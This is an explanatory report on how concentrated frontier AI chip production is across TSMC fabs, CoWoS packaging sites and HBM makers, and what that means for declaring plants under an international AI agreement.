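# Will frontier AI chip production stay concentrated in a few declarable sites?

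## How AI chips are made and how many sites make them today

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip for training or running AI models. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the rest outside China. None of the four owns a plant that can make accelerators, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For the most capable accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). Three other companies supply almost all the memory used in accelerators.

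Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would have states or companies declare the plants that make AI chips. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of chips, so an authority that knows each plant's output can estimate how many exist and ask where they went. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, adds the political argument that a verification system needs fewer players to agree because so few control production. How long this remains true depends on the number of plants, and counting them requires knowing how chips are made.

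### From wafer to accelerator

Production begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The wafers are 12 inches across, and each goes through about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node and has a label such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 2 nm, which doesn't match any measured length on the chip. For its 5 nm and newer nodes, TSMC relies on EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this.

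"Leading-edge logic" means processor dies made on the newest nodes in volume production. Those nodes change every few years, so the term is of little use unless the node is named. Volume production is sustained output of saleable chips for customers. Risk production comes earlier, before the maker has fully qualified the process. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), for example, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, scheduled risk production of the next node, A14, for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

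A finished wafer holds dozens of usable accelerator dies and some that fail. The share that work is the yield. *Methodology*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing, puts logic yields at advanced nodes between 50 and 85%, with lower yields for larger dies. Fab owners and analysts usually state capacity in wafers per month, which doesn't account for yield, so two fabs with equal capacity can ship quite different numbers of chips.

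Meanwhile, a memory maker produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a different fab, usually in a different country. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The amount per chip has risen steeply, from 80 GB on Nvidia's H100 to 288 GB on its B300.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. Intel has a rival method called EMIB. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because the logic dies and memory in a failed package are scrapped with it.

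According to Epoch AI, the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before an accelerator ships, and packaging starts about eight weeks before. An accelerator that ships in late June may therefore contain a die from April. Anyone comparing declarations from a fab, a memory plant and a packaging plant would have to allow for the lag.

### Sites, declarants and host states

Claims about how few plants make AI chips often run three counts together. A site is one fab or packaging campus that inspectors could treat as a single place. A declarant is the company or state that must report a site under an agreement. A host state is the one on whose territory the site stands. (Taiwan counts as a host state here. How an agreement would seat it is a separate and difficult political matter.)

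The number of declarants for TSMC's fabs would depend on who had to declare them. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists working fabs in Taiwan, mainland China, the United States and Japan, and another under construction in Germany. If the parent company had to declare, there would be one declarant for all of them. If the legal entity operating each plant had to declare, there would be several, since a wholly owned subsidiary runs the Arizona fab and a majority-owned one runs the fab in Japan. If host states had to declare, there would be four, and five once the German plant opened. Most of these fabs make older chips that are not relevant to an AI agreement, but the same choice arises for the fabs that make relevant ones.

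Sites are also hard to count. TSMC's annual report lists four large 12-inch fabs in Taiwan, but its website lists six (Fabs 12, 14, 15, 18, 20 and 22), probably because Fabs 20 and 22 were only starting up at the time of the report. Each fab is also a cluster of buildings, which TSMC calls phases, and a single phase would count as a whole factory elsewhere. Fab 18 in Tainan has eight phases. An agreement would need to define a site before any total meant much. The counts below treat each numbered TSMC fab as one site.

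### Which chips count as frontier

Any agreement would also need a scope threshold, the level of chip performance or output above which an owner must declare a plant. Here, a frontier AI chip is an accelerator that combines HBM with logic dies from the 5 nm family or a newer node. Epoch AI uses a similar range for logic, 3 to 5 nm, because current frontier accelerators use those nodes. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use variants of the 5 nm family that TSMC markets as 4 nm. Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm.

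The definition excludes phone processors, which are made on the same nodes but carry no HBM. It also excludes Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has four stacks of HBM but 7 nm logic. However, China's 7 nm accelerators are used for real AI work, and an agreement that ignored them would clearly be incomplete, so Chinese production needs a separate count alongside the main one.

### The baseline in late 2026

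The commonly quoted figure for logic chips is TSMC's 90% share, but sources differ on what it is a share of. The UN Scientific Advisory Board applies it to the world's most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI applies it to all advanced-node capacity, whatever the chips are for, and warns that the analysts behind the number may have included 7 nm, so it uses a range of 85 to 95% for 5 nm and below. These estimates may well come from the same original source, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

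Newer data are available only for the whole foundry market, including older nodes. TSMC held a record 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC puts its 2025 share at 40%, because it also counts packaging, testing and the output of companies that make their own chips as part of the market. These figures don't directly update the 90%, but TSMC earns most of its money from advanced nodes, so its record share of the wider market gives no reason to think that its lead in advanced logic had shrunk by late 2026.

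Only a few fabs account for that share. The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on AI risk, estimate that the 5 nm family is made in "two or three manufacturing plants", and that still appears correct. One is Fab 18 in Tainan, which has four 5 nm phases according to Tom's Hardware. The second is Fab 21 in Phoenix, Arizona, where the first phase has made 4 nm chips in volume since the last quarter of 2024, according to TSMC. Fab 15B is arguably a third, because the analyst newsletter Global Semi Research describes some of the later processing steps for 5 nm and 3 nm wafers moving there. If that is right, one wafer can pass through two fabs before it is finished, and inspectors at either would see only part of the work.

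The 5 nm family is no longer the only one that matters for AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) took 33% of its wafer revenue from 5 nm and 30% from 3 nm. 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, reported that 3 nm overtook 5 nm the next quarter, with 33% for 3 nm, 28% for 5 nm and 8% for 2 nm. Accelerators are also moving to newer nodes, with Nvidia's Rubin generation going to 3 nm. So far this has hardly changed where chips are made, since Fab 18 houses four 3 nm phases as well as 5 nm production. The 2 nm node adds two sites, Fab 20 in Hsinchu and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung.

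TSMC has four sites for 5 nm and newer logic in late 2026, three in Taiwan and one in the United States. Together they contain twelve to fourteen phases, depending on how far along two new buildings in Kaohsiung are. Samsung and Intel also have advanced fabs, but they make only a small share of the world's accelerators.

However, a count by node will keep changing. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, which is cheap because 3 nm reuses 85 to 90% of them, and it shifts capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines as orders require. A declaration that tied each building to one node could be out of date within months, without any new construction visible by satellite.

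Memory has more producers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM for frontier chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The figure in the treaty notes is "two or three companies", but three is the better figure for late 2026, not counting any Chinese entrants. Each is a separate declarant with its own plants, and SK Hynix and Samsung add South Korea as a host state.

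TSMC also dominates packaging. Up to the end of 2025, virtually all high-end accelerators used CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging process, according to Epoch AI. Analysts estimate that CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and they projected 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026.

Advanced packaging happens away from the wafer fabs. TSMC's directory (2025) gives separate addresses for Advanced Backend Fabs 7 and 8, in Chiayi County and Tainan. Tom's Hardware counts eleven packaging facilities, all in Taiwan, on seven numbered campuses in six places: Hsinchu, Tainan, Longtan, Taichung, Zhunan and Chiayi. Some of these campuses mainly do other kinds of packaging, so TSMC has at most seven CoWoS sites. Output is also uneven across them. AP8, the Tainan campus that TSMC converted from an old display factory, was due to pass 40,000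 CoWoS wafers per month by late 2026, around two-fifths of the projected world capacity. New plants elsewhere, including one that TSMC plans for Arizona, will reduce this concentration.

At company level, then, four declarants cover nearly all frontier chips today: TSMC for both logic and packaging, and the three memory makers.

### Where AI chips stand out

Some sites would be more useful to an agreement than others, because a plant that handles little besides accelerators is a better place to count them than a fab that makes them on the same line as phone chips. The best public evidence on which sites these are comes from Epoch AI, which estimated how much of each component the four big US designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used in 2025.

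Epoch AI uses company revenues to estimate how many chips of each type the four companies sold, then adjusts for inventory and for chips left unsold because of export controls. It multiplies those numbers by the die area, interposer area and gigabytes of HBM in each chip, adds an allowance for parts lost to poor yield, and divides the totals by world supply. To estimate the supply of logic, it divides TSMC's revenue at each node by an estimated wafer price and scales the result up to include other producers. For CoWoS it uses analysts' capacity estimates, and for HBM it uses the size of the market in dollars, about $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI then runs thousands of simulations with varied inputs to get a range around each result.

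Epoch AI has published the result in a short analysis and, with somewhat different numbers, in its full methodology:

| Component | Four designers' share, 2025 (short analysis) | Four designers' share, 2025 (full methodology) | Nvidia alone (full methodology) | Four designers' spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, 3–5 nm | about 12% | about 10% | 7.4% | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% | 58.5% | $8.3 billion |
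| HBM | over 90% | about 90% | 69.3% | $31.5 billion |

The estimates of the four designers' share of logic wafers differ mainly because they use different totals for supply. The short analysis uses a supply period that starts in September 2024, when output was lower, and gets a total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The quarterly estimates in the full methodology add up to about 3.8 million for calendar 2025. In both cases, the four designers used about 400,000 wafers.

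In 2025, about one in nine of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers held dies for these four companies' accelerators. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. On CoWoS packaging lines, the four companies' share was close to nine in ten. Packaging is also when an accelerator becomes recognizable from the outside, because the large amount of HBM proposed in the treaty notes as an identifying mark is only then in place.

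The table understates the share of HBM that goes into AI chips, because some of the HBM sold to buyers outside the four was for AI chips too. In the last quarter of 2024, those other buyers took more than a third of world supply. Epoch AI links this to Chinese companies stockpiling before US export controls took effect, and cites an estimate that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Those stacks were also for AI chips, though not American ones.

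Companies report revenue by business segment, so Epoch AI has to infer the number of each chip, and it also infers yields and die counts. It does not track Huawei, Meta, Microsoft or several smaller designers, and it treats the unassigned remainder as a rough signal that combines those companies' purchases, idle capacity and error. It considers its annual figures more reliable than its quarterly ones. Epoch AI's estimates broadly agree with outside ones. Its counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4 to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and its CoWoS estimates for AMD are close to JP Morgan's. Errors of that size are too small to close the gap between 12% and 90%.

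The data stop at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects AI's share of advanced logic to grow as accelerators move to 3 nm. Even if that share had doubled or tripled by now, most advanced logic wafers would still be for other products.

A high share shows that most of what passes through a CoWoS line is for AI, but an inspector also needs to know whether every AI chip passes through one. Chips bypass these lines when designers use EMIB or a Chinese packaging house instead. HBM is harder to avoid, because a frontier accelerator without it would lack the memory speed that large models need. On present evidence, HBM is the most dependable marker, and packaging is the most convenient place to count finished units. Logic fabs give the earliest warning, but inspectors would have to sort through a great many phone chips there.

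### Two measures of concentration

Talk of a "concentrated" industry needs numbers that can be followed over time. One is the effective number of producers. Take each producer's share of output as a fraction *s*, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / Σs²

When firms have equal shares, N equals the number of firms, so four producers with 25% each give an N of 4. N falls toward 1 as the shares become more unequal. With shares of 90, 5 and 5%, the squared shares add up to 0.815 and N is about 1.2. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, they add up to 0.52 and N is about 1.9. The leader's share is 20 points lower in the second case and there are four firms, but by this measure the industry is still more concentrated than one with two equal firms.

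Actual market shares give similar values of N. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the whole foundry market, Samsung 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Since every other foundry is smaller than SMIC, N for the whole market must be between 1.85 and 1.88. For logic at 5 nm and below, Epoch AI's range for TSMC's share gives an N between 1.1 and 1.4. N for HBM cannot exceed 3 while three companies make it, and N for CoWoS is at or very near 1.

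The effective number, N, would be the same whether TSMC made its chips in one fab or in twenty fabs on three continents. Because inspectors have to visit each site, a second measure is the smallest number of sites that together make at least 95% of output. If five sites made 60, 25, 8, 4 and 3% of all accelerator dies, the largest three would make 93% and the largest four 97%, so the answer would be four.

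Few owners publish output by site, so the number of sites that make 95% of today's output has to be estimated. If TSMC makes 90% of advanced logic, its fabs alone cannot reach 95%, so the list must include at least one other company's site. The 95% cut-off is also a judgment, and the remaining 5% is not trivial. In 2025, 5% of CoWoS output was about 32,000 wafers, well over half of what AMD used for its accelerators that year.

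## What keeps production concentrated

TSMC's lead in advanced logic has four main causes: the cost of a fab, the experience gained from running one, the effort of moving a design to another foundry, and reliance on suppliers that have no competitors. These causes limit the number of companies more than the number of plants, because an established company can take its money, know-how and customers to a new location.

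### The cost of a fab

A large fab for 3 nm or 2 nm chips costs roughly $20 billion or more. Most of that is spent on equipment, which costs the owner the same whether or not there are orders. Suppose a $20 billion fab can process 40,000 wafers per month, and the owner writes off the cost over five years. The charge is $4 billion a year, which is about $8,300 per wafer if the fab is full and $16,700 if it is half full, before wages, chemicals and electricity. The half-full figure is close to the full price of a 3 nm wafer, usually estimated at a little under $20,000.

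A company therefore needs to be fairly sure of its orders before it builds, and TSMC has the most orders. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion on plant and equipment that year, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July it had raised the range to $60–64 billion, which S&P Global (2026) linked to faster investment in 2 nm and advanced packaging. About 70–80% of the budget, or $42–51 billion, is for advanced nodes, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's results. At the rate TSMC forecast for the third quarter, its sales would equal the whole budget in about four months.

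The cost of a single fab can't fully explain why TSMC has around 90% of the market, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world used as many as 3.8 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. That is enough to fill about eight fabs of the size in the example, so several companies could in principle have run one or two each. But a company also has to spend billions more developing each node before it can sell anything made on it, and TSMC spreads that expense over far more wafers than anyone else.

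### Learning and yield

A new process starts with many defects. Engineers test the dies on each finished wafer, trace the failures to particular steps or machines, make changes and run more wafers. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a leading-edge fab, so a company with few orders gets few chances to learn. A company with many orders can try several fixes at once and will find rare faults sooner. Its yield rises, its dies get cheaper, and it wins more orders, which provide more data.

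The effect on price follows from a simple formula:

Cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

In this example, a wafer costs the customer $18,000 and has room for 60 large accelerator dies. Both yields below are within Epoch AI's range for advanced nodes.

| | 80% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 48 | 30 |
| Cost per good die | $375 | $600 |
| Wafers needed for 1 million good dies | about 20,800 | about 33,300 |

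The foundry with the lower yield would have to cut its wafer price to $11,250 to match its rival's cost per die. In the half-full fab described above, depreciation alone is higher than that per wafer. A challenger may therefore have to sell at a loss to get the orders it needs to improve.

Large dies make the problem worse. In the simplest yield model, defects fall at random and any defect kills a die, so yield = e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. For an accelerator die of 8 cm², yields of 80% and 50% correspond to about 0.03 and 0.09 defects per cm². The same two processes would yield about 97% and 92% on a 1 cm² phone chip. At the same wafer price, the worse process would raise the cost of each working accelerator die by 60%, but that of each phone die by only about 6%. Real accelerators have higher yields than this model predicts, because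 designers include spare circuits and sell chips with some parts switched off, but small dies are still the easier way to start on a new process.

Another advantage for TSMC is that phone chips usually move to a new node first, and accelerators follow when yields have improved. Nvidia, for example, is only now moving to 3 nm, while TSMC already sells 2 nm wafers. Phone customers have in effect paid for much of the learning that accelerator designers benefit from. New nodes are still expensive for TSMC. According to VectorShift's summary, 2 nm production will reduce TSMC's gross margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. TSMC can easily absorb that, with a forecast margin of 65–67% for the third quarter.

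A 60% higher die cost probably wouldn't be enough by itself to deter an accelerator designer. Logic was about 15% of what the four big US designers spent on components in 2025, so paying 60% more for every logic die would have raised the total by about 9%. Lost output and delay are likely to matter more. The designer needs 12,500 extra wafers to get a million good dies, and if yields improve more slowly than the foundry promised, the product is late and the HBM bought for it sits in storage.

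### Designing for one foundry

A foundry gives chip designers a process design kit, a set of files that describes the transistors the foundry can make, how they behave electrically and how closely they can be placed. Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect a processor to its HBM, and each block must be proven on that foundry's node. Engineers then lay out billions of transistors to fit the kit's rules, check signal timing and order a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer.

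Two foundries' 3 nm processes have different transistors and design rules. When moving a chip from one to the other, the designer can keep the high-level description of what the chip does but has to redo most of the physical layout, find or pay for new versions of the licensed blocks, buy new masks and test the result. For a leading-edge chip, this usually takes more than a year and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also takes engineers away from the next product.

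Staying with TSMC is much easier. Its A13 process, due around 2029, is a slightly shrunken version of A14 with the same design rules, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026). Customers can move to it with little redesign and get dies about 6% smaller.

Lock-in is weaker when a designer moves to an entirely new node, since the designer has to redo much of the layout anyway. New accelerators come out every year or two, so rival foundries get regular chances to bid. But a designer who chooses another foundry today probably won't have chips in volume for two or three years, so most accelerators that ship before 2029 will come from foundries that designers have already chosen. A design for one TSMC node can also be made in any TSMC fab that offers that node, so lock-in doesn't keep production in Taiwan.

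### Suppliers with no competitors

The most important of these suppliers is ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. It sold 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. Four of the 48 were high-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns. TrendForce puts their price at around $400 million each, about twice that of the standard low-NA type.

ASML's output of low-NA machines is rising quickly. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 machines for 2026. It planned a 30% increase for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. By October, ASML expected even this to fall short of demand, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). If a large logic fab needs 15 machines, 65 would equip about four fabs a year,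 but memory makers want many of them too. Machine counts understate the growth in wafer-processing capacity because each model is faster than the last. ASML's current low-NA machine can process 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor.

The main buyers of EUV machines are TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that TSMC is ASML's largest customer and was resisting price increases. TSMC had 56% of installed EUV machines in 2023, according to figures collected by TrendForce, but memory makers are catching up. Samsung has ordered about 20 machines, and Micron's purchases are rising from one in 2023 to eight by 2027, according to *ASML May Benefit More From the AI Memory War Than TSMC* (Castellano, 2026). Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reports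 that memory made up 51% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2026, and that South Korea accounted for 45% of sales and Taiwan for 23%. These percentages include older types of machine as well as EUV, and regional shares vary a lot between quarters. South Korea's was 22% in the previous quarter.

ASML will sell EUV machines to any chipmaker that can pay and that export rules allow, so Intel and Samsung can buy the same equipment as TSMC. Its monopoly on these machines still contributes to the near-monopoly in chips by limiting entry in two ways. First, Chinese companies have to make advanced chips with older tools because they can't buy EUV machines. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026) recounts that this is because the Dutch government, under US pressure, did not renew ASML's export license in 2019. Second, when machines are scarce, a newcomer has to compete for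 delivery slots with large customers that plan years ahead.

ASML in turn depends on Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, its only supplier of lenses and mirrors, whose capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. The next generation of machines, known as high-NA, won't change this. Intel already uses them for part of its production, Samsung and SK Hynix aim to use them for memory in 2028, and TSMC plans to start in 2030, according to ASML.

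Some proposals for AI agreements rely on these barriers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a fab for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years.

### From more than twenty companies to three

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make chips on the newest node, 130 nm. Each later node cost more to develop and needed more sales to pay for that development, and companies gradually dropped out. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to leave developing new logic nodes to foundries. AMD spun off its fabs as GlobalFoundries in 2009. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants, which shows how little they were worth without enough orders to fill them.

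GlobalFoundries withdrew from leading-edge chipmaking in August 2018, when it stopped work on its 7 nm process. It had already installed the necessary EUV machines in its New York fab, but it judged that too few customers would buy enough 7 nm wafers to repay the investment. AMD, its most important customer, moved its 7 nm chips to TSMC, which was already ahead and gained further volume. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, had also given up on nodes below 14 nm.

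That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Samsung had profits from memory and its own phones to support its foundry, and Intel had its own processors to fill its fabs. GlobalFoundries had nothing comparable. For a new entrant, a reliable source of orders or money may therefore matter as much as good technology.

### Pressures toward dispersal

The strongest pressure against concentration now comes from demand. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026, and according to VectorShift's summary, packaging capacity is so tight that it limits the growth of TSMC's customers. When TSMC is full, a rival has a better chance of filling its own fab, which helps it cover its fixed costs. Overflow orders also give the rival wafers to learn from. A foundry with a 50% yield is unattractive if TSMC has room, but much less so if the alternative is no chips. These orders could disappear quickly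 if AI spending fell, since TSMC would then have spare capacity at better yields.

Customers also have reason to want a second source, which protects them against shortages and helps them bargain when TSMC raises prices. A customer that pays to design for two foundries reduces its lock-in, and its orders give the second foundry experience. Only large designers can afford this, and they may well start with less important chips, so an announced deal is weak evidence that a foundry will make many frontier accelerators.

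Subsidies and tariffs mainly help producers cover fixed costs. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included about $52 billion for the chip industry, and ITPro's *Can the West bring chip production home?* also lists large programs in South Korea and Japan. Tariffs make imported chips more expensive, so domestic fabs can charge more. Taiwanese companies can avoid some US tariffs only by investing in American production, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), and under a January 2026 trade agreement they committed to invest $250 billion in US chip and AI industries. Much of this money supports new plants for existing producers. Public money has also had limited results where customers and experience were lacking. The European Union set a goal of 20% of world chip output by 2030, but an analyst at the research firm Gartner told ITPro that its share was 7–8% and that keeping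 that share would be a success.

Fear of a war or blockade around Taiwan mostly affects where chips are made. To rely less on the island, the US government wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the US impossible. More than 300 Taiwanese companies cover the steps from design to testing, and the skilled workers are there too, so a fab elsewhere starts at a disadvantage. An analyst at the research firm IDC told ITPro that making chips in the US may cost over 20% more. She expected the big cloud companies to accept the extra cost as insurance, but Apple and Qualcomm to be less willing. That willingness to pay offsets part of the higher cost of a new fab. It can also offset lock-in if customers decide to leave TSMC altogether,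 but most can get the same insurance for less money by ordering from TSMC's plant in Arizona.

None of these pressures gives chipmakers a second supplier of EUV machines. ASML's expansion will allow more fabs to open, but each new fab adds to demand for ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics.

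## TSMC's new fabs in the United States and Japan

TSMC is quickly spreading production to more places, which does not add a company to the list of declarants. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that nearly 20 plants were under construction. Over the next few years, TSMC intends to build 13 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six plants abroad. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the call published by 张, is the latest source for most of the dates below.

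### The fabs and their nodes

| Fab | Node | Status in late 2026 | Capacity | Start of volume production | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan | 5 nm family, 3 nm | Running | Eight phases | 2020 (5 nm), 2022 (3 nm) | Yes |
| New Tainan fab | 3 nm | On schedule | Unpublished | First half of 2027 | Likely |
| Further Tainan fab | 3 nm | Announced in October | Unpublished | First half of 2028 | Likely |
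| Fab 20, Hsinchu, and Fab 22, Kaohsiung | 2 nm | Running, with more phases starting up | 2 nm total to more than double in 2027 | Late 2025 | Yes, alongside phone chips |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Running | 20,000 wafers per month in the 2020 plan | Late 2024 | Yes |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Built; tools going in | Unpublished | Third quarter of 2027 | Likely |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm or newer | Under construction | Unpublished | Before 2030 | Likely |
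| Arizona, fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Applying for permits in January | Unpublished | No date | Likely |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | Under construction | Unpublished | 2028 | Possible |

The Arizona fabs are all phases of Fab 21, so they count as one site here, and the new Tainan fabs are part of an existing cluster. Most of this construction therefore expands existing sites. The main exception is Kumamoto, which will add a site and a host country.

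The first Arizona fab already makes frontier chips. Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025. TSMC hasn't named the products for the fabs still to open, but Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI and high-performance computing were driving the extra 3 nm capacity. Phone and car chips use 3 nm too, so any of these fabs could make them alongside AI chips.

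The second Kumamoto fab has changed node. In early 2024 TSMC planned to make 6 and 7 nm chips there. In January 2026 it said only that the technology would depend on customers and the market, and in April it settled on 3 nm, which it confirmed in October. At 6 nm the fab would have fallen outside the definition of a frontier chip plant used here, and at 3 nm it falls inside. An agreement that listed sites by name in 2025 would probably have left it out. (The first Kumamoto fab makes older specialty chips, such as image sensors.)

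TSMC starts its newest node in Taiwan and reserves land there for this purpose because, it says, engineers need to work closely with its research and development teams. The 5 nm family took about four and a half years to reach Arizona. The delay will be nearly five years for 3 nm if the second fab opens on time, and could be up to four for 2 nm. These delays only partly keep AI chip production in Taiwan, because accelerators usually use a node that is already a few years old. For example, Arizona was making 4 nm wafers while Nvidia's main products still used that node.

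### Why TSMC is building abroad

In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that building abroad requires enough government support and customers who value some geographic flexibility. Most of the large AI customers are American. In March 2025, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, both credited customer demand and denied that pressure from the Trump administration was the cause, though both had obvious reasons to play down any pressure. Evertiq's *US to hold over 20% of advanced chip capacity by 2030* (2025) reports TrendForce's view that TSMC first went to Arizona to reduce geopolitical risk and that trade tensions and tariffs then sped up the expansion.

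The January 2026 trade agreement between the US and Taiwan adds a specific reward for building in America. The two sides signed it as a memorandum on January 15. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) noted that the US government released a fact sheet instead of the full text. Besides the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies committed to invest, the main terms, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, are:

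- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment in the US chip supply chain.
- The US will cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The rate had been 20%.
- While a Taiwanese company is building chip capacity in the US, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duties, which are tariffs on national security grounds. It will pay a reduced rate on anything above the quota.
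- After the company finishes a plant, it may import 1.5 times the new capacity free of these duties.

If TSMC built a fab for 30,000 wafers per month, it could import the equivalent of 75,000 wafers per month duty-free during the approved construction period, but only 45,000 once the fab was complete. It would have to keep building to retain the larger quota. After construction, a company that used its full quota would import 1.5 units for every unit it made in the US, so 40% of its US supply would be domestic, which matches the US government's target.

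So far, this is mostly a promise of relief from a tariff that the US has yet to impose. EY (2026) describes a narrower tariff, in force since January 15, that puts a 25% duty on certain advanced computing chips, but only when the imports don't help build up the US technology supply chain. The US had still not imposed the broader chip tariff in June, when Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, asked it to settle the quotas and exemptions first, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

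The wider trade deal is also unsettled. A formal agreement followed the memorandum and confirmed the preferential treatment for chips, but Taiwan had to submit it to its legislature, according to the *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* from USTR, the US government's trade office. In November, USTR proposed a separate tariff of up to 15% on Taiwanese goods. 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reports that the proposal exempts semiconductors, computers and servers, and that a hearing is due in January 2027.

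The agreement can't have started the move to Arizona, since TSMC announced its first fab there in 2020 and had promised $165 billion ten months before the memorandum. It may have influenced TSMC's decision in July 2026 to add $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion. Even if the US never imposes a broad chip tariff, TSMC has customers who want the capacity.

The quotas might also help an AI agreement. To apply them, US officials would need to know the capacity of each new Taiwanese-owned fab in the US and how much its owner imported. A chip declaration would require these figures, among others, but officials would collect them for trade purposes and could keep them confidential.

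### Delays and costs

When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, it planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. High-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, as first planned. The fab opened with 4 nm technology instead of the planned 5 nm.

The second Arizona fab has slipped more. TSMC first aimed for 2026, then for 2028, and now expects the third quarter of 2027, roughly a year after the first target. The second Kumamoto fab was due to start operating by the end of 2027 and is now due in 2028, but it will make much more advanced chips than TSMC first intended. It is therefore sensible to allow for an error of about a year either way in the dates for TSMC's foreign fabs. Since 2025, TSMC has mostly brought its Arizona dates forward as demand for AI chips has grown,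 but it could push them back in a downturn. Wei gave no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, which TSMC will spend according to market conditions.

Even a fab that opens on time takes much longer in Arizona than in Taiwan. The first two Arizona fabs will each have taken between four and five years from announcement to volume production. TSMC announced the further Tainan fab in October 2026 and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. The comparison is a little unfair, because TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before announcing the fab, and Arizona had no cluster like Tainan's to build on. But anyone keeping a list of declared plants would have years of notice of a new fab in Arizona and possibly less than two years in Tainan.

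Foreign fabs also cost more to run. TSMC expects the start-up of its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and 3–4 points in the next several years, according to 张. At TSMC's forecast revenue for the fourth quarter of 2026, 3–4 points would be $1.6–2.1 billion per quarter.

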